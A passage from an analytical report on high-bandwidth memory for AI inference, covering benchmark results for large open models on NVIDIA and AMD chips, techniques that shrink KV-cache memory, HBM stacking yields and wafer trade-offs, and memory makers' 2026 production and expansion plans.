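The clearest comparison in AgentX is between NVIDIA's B200 and B300, which have the same bandwidth, though the B300 has 50% more HBM. Both ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, in groups of eight chips with 3 TB of ordinary DRAM attached. The results below come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, and the HBM totals are calculated from each chip's capacity.

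| | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total HBM (GB) | 1,536 | 2,304 |
| Tokens of cache that fit in HBM | 22 million | 43 million |
| Simultaneous sessions in the test | 196 | 384 |
| Input found in HBM cache | 73% | 91% |
| Input found in DRAM cache | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

With 50% more HBM, the eight B300s could hold almost twice as much cache as the eight B200s. If each weight takes half a byte, the weights fill about 800 GB on either system. That leaves about 740 GB for caches on the B200s and 1,500 GB on the B300s, a ratio close to the measured one. The single-chip example in the theory showed the same effect with a much smaller model.

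SemiAnalysis attributes the B300's higher hit rate to its larger cache. However, the B300s were serving nearly twice as many sessions, so both systems had room for about 112,000 tokens per session. Something else must have contributed, such as the particular mix of sessions in each run. The firm also finds that the two chips deliver similar performance for the same total cost, so the extra HBM made each chip more productive without making tokens much cheaper.

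The H200, an older chip with 141 GB, could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users at a competitive cost. With more users, it had to rely on caches in DRAM, and delays became unreasonable.

Results for another model show that performance depends heavily on factors other than HBM. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* compares five chips on AgentX, each with about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and generating 125 tokens per second for each user. The token totals are mostly input tokens.

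| Chip | HBM (GB) | Total tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 288 | 52,305 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 192 | 24,804 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 | 17,282 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 | 14,724 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 | 11,648 |

The GB300 has 50% more HBM than the GB200 and produces 2.1 times the output. The B300 also has 50% more HBM than the B200 but produces only 17% more output. The extra capacity may not explain all of either gain, because the newer chips are also faster at 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300, B300 and MI355X have the same amount of HBM at the same speed, yet their outputs differ by a factor of up to 4.5. The GB300 sits in a rack where fast links join 72 chips, and Quilici and colleagues attribute much of the MI355X's shortfall to AMD's software.

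Software changes can have effects as large as new hardware. Quilici and colleagues report that a new scheduling rule in the SGLang engine raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output by 141% on the same chips, although the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. In AMD's own engine, a better rule for choosing what to keep in the cache raised the share of input found there from 5.6% to 96%. Before that change, the chips were recomputing text that a better-managed cache would have supplied, and more HBM would have helped little.

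### Lower precision

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory capacity and bandwidth the weights need by the same factor, which can make the difference in whether a model fits on a server. The 16-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.51 TB, according to SGLang's *GLM 5.3*, so it does not fit on a server with eight AMD MI300X chips, which have a combined 1.5 TB. The 8-bit version takes up about half as much. Operators can also store the KV cache in 8 bits, which halves its size.

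The speedup from smaller weights depends on the software. On the L4, Chen compared Qwen-2.5-7B with 16-bit weights to versions with roughly 4-bit weights, which should cut the step time to about a quarter. The software tuned for that chip came close, reducing the step from 62.3 to 17.4 ms, a 3.6-fold speedup. Another popular program achieved only a 1.4-fold speedup, and a third was 5% faster because it converted the weights back to 16 bits before using them.

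The L4's 17.4 ms is not far behind the H100's 11.8 ms with 16-bit weights, even though the L4 has no HBM and costs less than a tenth as much to rent. A small model that serves one user at a time may therefore not need HBM. But large models with many users would need more than the L4's 24 GB of memory.

Chen measured speed but not the quality of the answers, which can suffer when weights lose precision. Much of the possible memory saving has also already been made. The table above includes 4-bit results, and vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* offers a smaller GLM model with most of its weights in 4 bits. Zhao and Liu doubt that precision can fall much further and suggest two bits as the likely minimum. Going from 16 bits to four cut memory use to a quarter, but going from four to two would at most halve it again.

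### Smaller caches

Designers can shrink a model's KV cache by changing how its attention works, which saves memory capacity and bandwidth. Wang and colleagues report that at 16-bit precision the cache takes 502 KB per token for Llama-3.1-405B, 248 KB for Qwen3-Coder-480B, 188 KB for Qwen3-235B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3. The first three models let several parts of the attention calculation share stored keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, which is about a seventh the size of Llama's.

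DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to reduce cache memory further, to about 35 KB per token. This estimate divides the memory left for caches in the AgentX test by the number of tokens it held, and lower precision may account for some of the reduction. Designs like these need extra arithmetic. A model also has to be trained to use them, so an operator can't simply add them to an existing model.

Other methods discard part of the cache while the model runs. Chen Zhang describes this kind of cache compression as a choice about what to store. Like the designs above, it saves both capacity and bandwidth, but the model can't go back to deleted entries. This is a particular risk for coding agents, which may need a detail from many turns earlier.

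Operators can also waste capacity by storing the same cache several times. A common way to split a model among chips gives every chip a full copy of a compressed cache like DeepSeek's. The cloud company Vultr ran GLM-5, which uses such a cache, on eight B200s. After loading the weights, each chip had 64 GiB left for caches, and the server could hold 691,392 tokens, at about 100 KB per token on each chip. All eight chips stored the same data. The server could hold fewer than five of AgentX's median requests.

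Splitting the cache among the chips instead could in principle make room for up to eight times as many tokens, but the chips would have to communicate more. Quilici and colleagues report measurements of a related change to AMD's engine that gave each chip different layers of GLM-5.2 during prefill. Each chip could then hold 3.7 times as many cache blocks, and output under heavy load doubled.

### Sparse attention

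Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache a model reads. In most models, each new token draws on every earlier token. In GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention calculation then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. With AgentX's median input, that is about 1.4% of the entries.

LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) points out that this reduces bandwidth use and arithmetic but not the memory capacity needed. The model might need any earlier token at the next step, so the whole cache normally stays in HBM. Memory therefore fills up as quickly as before, and output stops growing as more requests arrive.

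The indexer itself takes time to run, because it has to scan its own, smaller cache of the whole text. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai found that neighbouring layers can often share one selection of tokens. VentureBeat reports that their method, IndexCache, made generation up to 1.48 times as fast with 200,000-token inputs and cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 1.82. GLM-5.3 has a similar feature that runs the indexer in only one of every four layers.

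HiSparse also saves HBM capacity by moving most of the cache to ordinary DRAM. It keeps recently used entries in a small HBM buffer and fetches any others that the indexer selects. The chip still reads the same entries, so the model's answers don't change. LMSYS tested this with GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, using requests with 32,000 input and 8,000 output tokens. With 256 simultaneous requests, HiSparse produced more than three times as much output as sparse attention alone. With longer texts on another NVIDIA chip, the H20, the gain reached five times. With only a few requests, HiSparse was slightly slower, because fetching entries took time and HBM was not yet full. An earlier paper, *ESS* (2025), proposed the same kind of transfer for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

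vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes a version that avoids this penalty by leaving caches in HBM until space runs short. On eight H200s, it let GLM-5.3 handle its full context of one million tokens, which had been impossible on that hardware. The reason is clear from the sizes involved. At 8-bit precision, the weights take up about 93 GB of each chip's 141 GB. Going by Vultr's figures for GLM-5, an 8-bit cache for a million tokens would need about 50 GB more on every chip.

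vLLM's developers compared their method with ordinary offloading, in which the chip has to bring a request's whole cache back into HBM before it can continue. Both methods had 512 GiB of DRAM. The test used 13-turn coding conversations that began with about 74,000 tokens, and the new method ran substantially more requests at once. Some limits remain, because the indexer's own cache stays in HBM and grows with the length of the text.

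It is less clear how well these gains carry over to AgentX's traffic. Quilici and colleagues say that HiSparse support for systems that separate prefill from decode, which is still in development, makes longer texts possible but does not yet raise output with many simultaneous users. LMSYS got its threefold gain with fixed-length requests, which are easier to manage than sessions that grow, pause and split.

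### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves bandwidth by producing several tokens per memory read. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in one step and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Exact checking does not change output quality.

The saving depends on how many guesses are right. In its GLM-5.3 test, vLLM drafted three tokens at a time, so each step could produce at most four tokens, including one from the main model. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also make the chip read more experts, so the saving is smaller than the number of tokens suggests. The saving is hard to measure in AgentX because a draft model may guess synthetic text unusually well or badly. The AgentX team therefore measures how many guesses each model accepts on real coding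 tasks and applies that number during the replay.

Speculative decoding uses some extra capacity because the draft model has its own weights and cache. It also enlarges the buffers that vLLM needs for sparse attention. These buffers normally hold twice as many tokens as the indexer selects, but they must hold five times as many as it selects when speculative decoding guesses three tokens. An operator short of HBM capacity may have to give up some of the savings from one technique to use the other.

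A lack of memory capacity can even rule out speculative decoding. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit in a server with eight B200s. One way to run it is to place different layers on different servers, but until recently vLLM could not combine that arrangement with speculative decoding. Quilici and colleagues found that the B200 therefore performed much worse than AMD's MI355X, whose servers have 50% more HBM.

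### Moving caches to DRAM and solid-state drives

An operator can also move the caches of idle requests out of HBM and reload them when needed. This saves HBM capacity but not bandwidth. It makes sense when reloading a cache is faster than recomputing it. In one test with AMD's engine, reloading a 32,000-token cache from DRAM took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. For DeepSeek V4, Quilici and colleagues report that adding DRAM to vLLM raised output by 82% and cut the average time per request by 47%, compared with recomputing caches that no longer fit in HBM.

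The method needs a lot of DRAM. Serving engines typically copy every new cache entry to DRAM while it is still in HBM, so a small DRAM store mostly duplicates what is in HBM. Quilici and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM as HBM cache. In the B300 test, where nearly all the caches fitted in HBM, 3 TB of DRAM supplied only 1.4% of the input.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also make most of the world's ordinary DRAM. Moving caches out of HBM therefore eases the HBM shortage partly by increasing demand on the same factories. Ma and Patterson note that the prices of all kinds of memory and storage rose sharply in 2026.

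Solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory, offer far more space but respond more slowly. In material reposted by the IT company WWT, NVIDIA puts access times in nanoseconds for HBM and DRAM and in microseconds for a local drive. It recommends drives for caches that a model may reuse soon, and shared network storage only for data that no one is waiting for. AgentX does not yet allow drives, so it does not measure how much they help, though SemiAnalysis plans to add them. Half of the gaps between turns in AgentX sessions last less than four seconds, which leaves little time to move a large cache to a drive and back. Drives may help more in the tenth of gaps that last over a minute.

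### High-bandwidth flash and on-chip memory

High-bandwidth flash, the stacked flash memory that Ma and Patterson recommend, would sit in the chip package. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the work. One stack could hold an estimated 512 GB and read data as fast as an HBM4 stack. But each read would take microseconds to begin and would return at least 4,096 bytes, compared with 32 for HBM.

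The performance results so far are simulations. Ju and colleagues simulated chips that kept their weights in flash and their caches in HBM. When data was arranged in memory in the usual way, calculations needed only a small part of each 4,096-byte read, and the chips ran 1.6 to 6.7 times slower than with HBM alone. Rearranging the weights to match the order of the calculation, and fetching them early, brought the simulated speed within 10% of the speed with HBM alone.

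Wang and colleagues simulated an H200 with six flash stacks added to its HBM. The extra space allowed much larger batches, and average output per chip rose to 2.5 times the original level when each token could take up to 100 ms. Unlike Ju and colleagues, they also put the KV cache in flash, despite the wear from frequent writes. From DeepSeek's published traffic, they calculate that each decode chip would write about 27 TB of cache per day, while 1 TB of durable flash could withstand 55 TB of writes per day for five years. But a chip with 2.5 times the output would also write about 2.5 times as much, or 67 TB per day, slightly more than the 1.15 TB of flash in their design could withstand. A model with Llama's larger cache would write several times more than that. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that flash could last up to 50 times longer if it only had to hold data for a short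 time, which would solve the problem if it works in practice.

Chips that rely on on-chip memory (SRAM) instead of HBM have plenty of bandwidth but very little capacity. Holding GLM-5.3's weights at 8-bit precision would take the SRAM of more than 1,900 of Google's TPU 8i chips. One median AgentX request would fill the SRAM of another 37, using Vultr's figure of 100 KB per token. AgentX has not yet published results for Cerebras or Groq, so there is no direct comparison between their SRAM-based chips and HBM chips on long coding sessions.

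### What benchmarks miss about private deployments

AgentX tests open models on public software, while much of the world's AI runs on private models and software. SemiAnalysis believes that Kimi K3 has about as many weights as Anthropic's largest models, but the cache matters at least as much for long sessions, and outsiders don't know how large those models' caches are. They also don't know what precision the companies use or how accurate their draft models are. The methods above change memory use by factors of two to seven, so a private system could need several times more or less HBM per session than the open models.

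The recorded traffic is also incomplete because Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt their models' reasoning and add instructions on their own servers. Quilici and colleagues therefore had to estimate the true length of each request. The sessions come from the staff of one research firm, who use agents heavily. Ordinary chat has shorter texts and needs much less cache.

A chip's total output also depends heavily on how fast a company chooses to serve each user. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B NVIDIA Blackwell*, a B300 running GLM-5.3 reaches 42,047 tokens per second in its best configuration, about 2.4 times its output when each user gets 125 tokens per second. An AI company that runs thousands of research agents overnight could accept a slower speed per user in exchange for the higher total output, while one selling a coding assistant might not.

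AgentX keeps a fixed number of sessions open for an hour, while a real service has busy and quiet periods and needs spare chips for failures and sudden demand. Multiplying a benchmark result by the number of chips in the world would therefore overstate their total output, unless companies can fill the quiet hours with work that can wait.

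## Manufacturing evidence on wafer use and yield

HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Its dies are larger for the same number of bits, and manufacturers lose some good dies when they stack them. Output therefore depends on how many wafers manufacturers give to HBM and how many working stacks they get from each wafer.

### From wafer to AI chip

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers. A factory builds the memory cells and their wiring layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that usually take about three months. Dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a die, but DRAM dies have spare rows and columns of cells, so a die with only a few faulty cells can still work.

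For HBM, the factory also makes through-silicon vias by etching thousands of deep, narrow holes in each die, lining them with insulation and filling them with copper. A void in the copper or a leak in the insulation can break the connection between layers, although spare vias can replace some of the defective ones.

The manufacturer then fixes the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds down its back until it reaches the vias. A wafer starts out 775 microns thick, which is also the maximum height of a finished HBM4 stack. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, which covers an August talk by SK Hynix's Jaesik Lee, puts the memory dies in a sixteen-high stack at around 50 microns, so grinding removes more than 90% of the silicon and leaves dies that crack and warp easily. The average must be somewhat lower, because sixteen memory dies and a base die must fit within 775 microns. That leaves less than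 46 microns for each die and the gap beside it, compared with 60 in a twelve-high stack and 86 in an eight-high one.

After cutting the wafer, the manufacturer picks out the memory dies that passed their tests and bonds them in a stack on a base die. All of the stack's data passes through the base die, so a fault there can waste all the good memory above it. Micron makes both kinds of die in its own factories.

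Testing dies before stacking keeps most bad ones out, but it can't catch damage from bonding. The manufacturer therefore also tests the finished stack, including at full speed. Some stacks work but are too slow for the customer.

TSMC or another packaging company then mounts the stacks and the processor on an interposer. If each stack had a 99% chance of surviving this step, all eight stacks would survive on 92% of Rubin chips, and all twelve on 89% of AMD's MI455X chips. If one fails, the chipmaker can lose the processor and the other stacks too. These losses occur after the memory maker delivers its stacks, so its yield figures normally exclude them.

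Memory makers rarely publish how long each step takes, but wafer processing alone takes months, so a company that starts more HBM wafers today waits months for the extra stacks. Adding equipment for the later steps is faster than building a new DRAM factory, which takes years. In November 2026, SK Hynix was discussing orders for machines to bond, cut and inspect HBM4 and planned to have them running in the first half of 2027, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (권 (2026), in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*).

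### Bonding the layers

SK Hynix bonds the whole stack in a single heating step, a method called mass reflow with moulded underfill. The heat melts tiny solder bumps between the dies, and a liquid compound fills the gaps and hardens. Heating the stack once is fast, but thin dies can warp while the solder melts.

Samsung and Micron have mainly used thermal compression with a non-conductive film. The film goes between the dies, and a machine heats and presses each new die onto the stack. The pressure helps keep the dies flat, but bonding one layer at a time is slower.

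In hybrid bonding, the manufacturer polishes copper pads and the insulation around them until they are almost perfectly flat, then joins the two surfaces directly, without solder.

| Method | Height | Heat | Main threats to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass reflow with moulded underfill | Bumps and filler take up space between dies | Filler conducts heat fairly well | Warped dies, gaps that don't fill |
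| Thermal compression with film | Bumps and film take up space, but pressure keeps the gap small | Film usually conducts heat less well | Uneven pressure, trapped air, repeated heating |
| Hybrid bonding | Almost no gap | Heat passes most easily between dies | Dust, surfaces that aren't flat enough |

SK Hynix's sixteen-high HBM4, which customers were still testing in August, has gaps half as large as those in its twelve-high version. Lee said the main manufacturing challenge was filling these gaps while controlling warping.

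Heat is also a growing problem. Thinner dies increase the proportion of oxide in the stack, which conducts heat poorly, and faster pins produce more heat in the same area. By SK Hynix's figures, the thermal burden has grown 2.2-fold over the HBM generations that Lee compared. The company has developed heat-conducting blocks for its stacks, but it can't add them to a generation that is already in design.

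Hybrid bonding would help with stack height and heat, but manufacturers have repeatedly put it off. Samsung committed to it for HBM4 in May 2025. JEDEC then raised the height limit from the 720 microns of HBM3E to 775, which made hybrid bonding less urgent. SK Hynix now expects to use it for HBM5 at the earliest, and the industry is discussing a limit of 825 to 900 microns for twenty-high stacks, which could delay it again. SK Hynix's output over the next year or so therefore depends mostly on how well its present method works with thinner dies.

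### How losses multiply

A manufacturer can't usually replace a bad layer in a finished stack, so every layer has to work. If each layer has the same chance of success and failures are independent, the share of working stacks is that chance multiplied by itself once for every layer:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success per layer | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
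| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

A small difference in yield per layer has a large effect on the yield of the stack. At 97% per layer, nearly a third of twelve-high stacks fail, and each failure wastes up to twelve good dies. This calculation treats layer failures as independent, but a badly adjusted machine can spoil many layers at once. It also ignores spare vias, which can rescue some stacks, and assumes that a layer is as easy to bond in a tall stack as in a short one. Taller stacks need thinner dies and narrower gaps, so the calculation probably understates how much harder they are to make.

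Taller stacks put more memory on each chip but produce less memory in total from the same dies. A factory that switches from twelve-high to sixteen-high stacks gets about 11% fewer working bits at 97% yield per layer, and about 4% fewer at 99%.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a wafer has 500 HBM dies of 3 GB each and 80% of them work. The 400 good dies are enough for 33 stacks of twelve. If 70% of the stacks work, the wafer produces about 23 stacks, or 840 GB, just under the 24 stacks needed for three Rubin chips. A million Rubin chips would then need about 340,000 DRAM wafers, or 300,000 if 80% of the stacks worked.

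### Micron's figures for the trade ratio

Micron has given the clearest public figures for the trade ratio. In the *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, put the ratio with DDR5 at three to one and said it would increase with future generations. In May 2026, Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said HBM needed more than three times the wafer capacity per bit, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026).

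Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)* (2025), a summary of Micron's June 2025 earnings call, puts the ratio for HBM4 above three and "moving towards 4". This is weaker evidence than the prepared remarks because the wording comes from the summary. Micron has given no separate number for HBM4E, but its statements imply a higher ratio than for HBM4. The company has some interest in telling investors that supply will stay tight, but there are real physical reasons for a high ratio.

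Micron's statements don't break the ratio down. The vias and the circuits that send data through so many connections at once take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. HBM4 doubled the number of data pins, so it needs more of both. Stacking losses raise the ratio further. If an HBM die needed twice the area per bit, and two thirds of good dies ended up in working stacks, the ratio would be 2 ÷ ⅔, or three. Raising that share to 80% would lower the ratio to 2.5. Better stacking yields therefore work against the increase Micron expects.

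A higher trade ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer HBM bits per wafer, because ordinary DRAM is improving too. Micron builds HBM4 on its 1-beta process and plans to build HBM4E on 1-gamma, which fits 30% more bits into the same area. If the ratio rose from three for HBM4 to four for HBM4E, each measured against ordinary DRAM on the same process, HBM bits per wafer would fall by only about 2.5%. If it rose to 3.5, they would increase by about 11%. A forecast that applied the higher ratio but left out the denser process would underestimate HBM bits per wafer.

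### Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM

If manufacturers made only ordinary DRAM and then moved 10% of their wafers to HBM, they would lose 10% of their ordinary bits. At a trade ratio of three, they would gain only a third of that as HBM, or 3.3% of the original output. The table shows the same calculation for larger shares, with the original output set at 100.

| Wafers used for HBM | Ordinary bits | HBM bits, ratio of 3 | HBM bits, ratio of 4 | All bits, ratio of 3 |
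|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 93.3 |
| 20% | 80 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 86.7 |
| 30% | 70 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 80.0 |

With HBM at 20% of wafers, moving another 10% of all wafers to HBM would raise its output by half and cut ordinary DRAM output by an eighth. Manufacturers can therefore expand HBM output much faster than they can build DRAM factories, as long as they have enough stacking equipment and base dies. The shift leaves less DRAM for phones, computers and ordinary servers. Micron told investors in early 2025 that HBM's growth and trade ratio were already constraining the supply of other DRAM.

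In the short run, then, the number of DRAM wafers doesn't set a fixed limit on HBM, because makers can shift wafers to it from other DRAM. How many they shift depends on their contracts and on what each product earns. Mehrotra said in December 2025 that meeting the demand would require more cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chipmakers process wafers, and that cleanrooms were taking longer to build.

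The trade ratio also affects how much operators gain by moving KV caches from HBM to ordinary DRAM. A gigabyte of DRAM uses about a third of the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of HBM. The AgentX team recommended up to three times as much DRAM as HBM cache, and at that upper limit the added DRAM uses about as many wafers as the HBM cache itself. However, the added DRAM doesn't require more stacking and packaging, as adding HBM would.

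### Reported yields in 2026

None of the three manufacturers regularly publishes its HBM yield. The figures below come from press reports, most of them based on unnamed industry sources.

| Date | Product | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Samsung HBM4E, in reliability tests | 70% or more |
| July 21 | Samsung HBM4 | About 70% |
| August 10 | Samsung HBM4 | Close to 80% |
| November 6 | SK Hynix HBM4 | Mid-60s |
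| November 12 | SK Hynix HBM4 | Above 70% |

The HBM4E figure has the clearest origin. Samsung's chief technology officer, Song Jai-hyuk, gave it at an internal meeting on June 30, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News (정 and 임 (2026), in *삼성, HBM4E 수율 70% 넘겼다…HBM 초격차 총력전*). Samsung had begun sending customers twelve-high samples only a month earlier, so the figure describes a product in development. The industry usually considers a process mature once its yield reaches 80%.

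ETNews reported in July that some in the industry put the yield of Samsung's HBM4 at about 70% (권 (2026), in *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*). By August it was close to 80%, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%*, published by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. If the reports are accurate, Samsung brought the yield of a new generation near the mature level about six months after starting mass production in February.

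The two SK Hynix figures were reported six days apart. The news agency Newspim put the yield in the mid-60% range (조 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*), while the newspaper Chosun Biz put it above 70%, as relayed by 杨 (2026), in *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*. The yield is unlikely to have risen five percentage points that quickly. More likely, the sources had figures from different dates or counted different things. SK Hynix itself said only that its HBM4 yields were among the best in the industry, both in wafer processing and in later steps, and had exceeded its original plan.

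Micron has not given a yield percentage either. Bhatia said that HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected and that output was growing about twice as fast as it had for twelve-high HBM3E.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Yields of 80% for Samsung and 70% for SK Hynix do not establish that Samsung is ahead, because a yield can describe the share of good dies on a DRAM wafer, the share of stacks that pass their final test, or the combined result of every step. For example, the July report on Samsung put the yield of its HBM4 at about 70%, but noted that the yield of the 1c DRAM used in those stacks had passed 80% early in the year.

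Suppose one company gets good dies from 80% of its wafer area, and 80% of the stacks it builds from them work. It could report a yield of 80%, although only 64% of the dies it started end up in working stacks. A rival that reported a 70% yield for the whole process would waste less silicon.

Yield also depends on the speed customers require. A stack that fails at 11 Gb/s per pin might pass at 10, so yield can rise when a chip designer accepts slower memory. NVIDIA's reported cut to Rubin's bandwidth target may have had this effect. Two companies with equal yields can get different amounts of memory from a wafer if one uses a denser DRAM process. Samsung's 1c process is a generation newer than the 1-beta process in Micron's HBM4.

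Changes over time at one company are more informative, if the sources calculate yield the same way. Raising yield from 60% to 70% gives 16.7% more stacks from the same inputs, as Chosun Biz reported, and going from 70% to 80% gives another 14.3%. At 80%, eliminating every remaining failure would add only 25% more. Yield improvements can therefore add noticeably to HBM4 output in a single year, but they can't double it from these levels.

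Some of the gain may also disappear when production moves to a new generation. In *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*, Wang (2026) expects HBM4E to be harder to manufacture at scale. Wang also reports that Samsung's semiconductor chief warned executives in August that HBM4's success did not prove the company's recovery was complete.

### NVIDIA's turn to eight-high stacks

NVIDIA originally planned to give Rubin Ultra, its chip for the second half of 2027, up to 1 TB of HBM4E in twelve-high stacks. In August 2026 The Information reported that NVIDIA had tested at least three versions with different amounts of memory, including some with eight-high stacks or the older HBM4. The Korean outlet iNews24, relaying that report, said some samples had 192 GB and 256 GB (권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). The current Rubin has 288 GB. The reported reasons for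 testing these versions were a possible shortage of HBM4E and doubts about the yield of its twelve-high stacks.

These sizes are consistent with eight stacks of eight dies each. HBM4 dies hold 3 GB, which gives 192 GB in total, and the 4 GB dies that SK Hynix has previewed for HBM4E would give 256 GB.

*Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-high HBM4 for its Vera Rubin systems, and gives heat, packaging yields and supply as reasons. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) adds cost as a reason. The two suppliers aim to begin volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027, according to a ZDNet Korea report cited in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). NVIDIA had not settled Rubin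 Ultra's final specification in August, so the plan could still change.

Shorter stacks let the same dies supply many more chips. Two twelve-high stacks contain enough dies for three eight-high ones, and a smaller share of the shorter stacks fails. If 70% to 80% of twelve-high stacks work and all losses occur layer by layer, about 79% to 86% of eight-high stacks should work. The same DRAM dies would then produce 62% to 69% more working stacks, but only 8% to 13% more bits.

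A shorter stack has as many data pins as a taller one, so total bandwidth would rise with the number of stacks if pin speeds stayed the same. A Rubin chip with eight-high stacks would have 192 GB instead of 288 GB but the same 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, so it could read its whole memory 100 times per second instead of 67. Capacity would therefore limit the number of AI agents on each chip more often than it does now.

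Whether the world could run more agents in total depends partly on how operators group the chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, as in the AgentX comparison, eight chips with 192 GB each have about half as much room for caches as eight with 288 GB. Every group needs its own copy of the weights, so even with 65% more groups of the 192 GB chips, total cache space would fall by about a fifth. In racks of 72 chips, one copy takes up only a small part of the memory, and the same 65% increase would raise total cache space by about 8%.

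The extra stacks are useful only if NVIDIA can get enough processors, packaging and electricity for the additional chips. If processors were scarcer than memory, NVIDIA would have a reason to put as much memory as possible beside each one. Its interest in shorter stacks suggests that it expects HBM to be scarcer than processors in 2027, although their lower heat and better packaging yields would be attractive even without a shortage. Forecasts based only on bits would miss most of the effect, since the number of stacks could grow by about two thirds while bits grew by about a tenth.

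## Company reports of HBM output and expansion

According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and confirmed that some were choosing shorter stacks to spread it over more AI chips. Shorter stacks need more base dies and more assembly work for the same number of bits, and SK Hynix said it had already planned for this.

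Earnings calls are the most direct public evidence about HBM supply. The three makers report their revenue, contracts, spending and factory dates, but they don't usually reveal how many wafers they use for HBM or how many bits of HBM they ship.

### SK Hynix

TrendForce estimated that SK Hynix had over half of the HBM market in late 2025 and that Samsung and Micron had about a quarter each, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. SK Hynix may have lost its lead since then. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung earned more from HBM than SK Hynix did in the third quarter of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

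In that quarter, SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won, or about $78 billion, and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. Revenue rose 32% from the previous quarter, mostly because of higher prices. The company shipped only about 10% more DRAM bits, and its flash memory shipments fell slightly. Shipments of DDR5 for servers grew by more than 40%. If server DDR5 made up a quarter of the company's DRAM, its growth would account for the whole 10%, so growth in total DRAM shipments is a poor guide to HBM output.

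SK Hynix expects a larger increase in the fourth quarter, with DRAM bit shipments up about 25% from the third as it expands HBM4 production and moves more lines to 1c, its newest DRAM process. It also expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue.

Switching from HBM3E to HBM4 also increases bandwidth. If a maker that shipped only HBM3E switched half its stacks to HBM4, it would ship the same capacity but 70% more bandwidth, assuming the memory speeds of NVIDIA's GB300 (HBM3E) and Rubin (HBM4).

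SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the biggest cloud companies. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that these agreements typically run for five years and let prices follow the market within an agreed range. They cover more than half of the company's 2027 and 2028 production capacity for all memory, including HBM.

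SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were in effect sold out until 2029. 권 and 박 explain that this includes demand still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. The company has agreed HBM volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers.

Most near-term growth in HBM4 comes from M15X, a factory in Cheongju, South Korea. SK Hynix opened it ahead of schedule in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025), and plans to reach full capacity there by the end of 2026. The next large addition is at Yongin, south of Seoul, where the first phase of a new group of factories should begin full operation in 2027.

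Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, puts SK Hynix's capital spending at 40 trillion won or more in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and the company expects a sharp rise in 2027. A lack of money doesn't appear to be limiting its expansion. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was twice its minimum spending plan for the whole year, and it intends to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026.

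SK Hynix is speeding up construction of the building shells at Yongin and at M17, another plant in Cheongju, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. A finished shell lets the company add output sooner if demand stays high, but it doesn't guarantee more memory, because the company can hold off on equipping it if demand weakens.

### Samsung and the HBM3E delay

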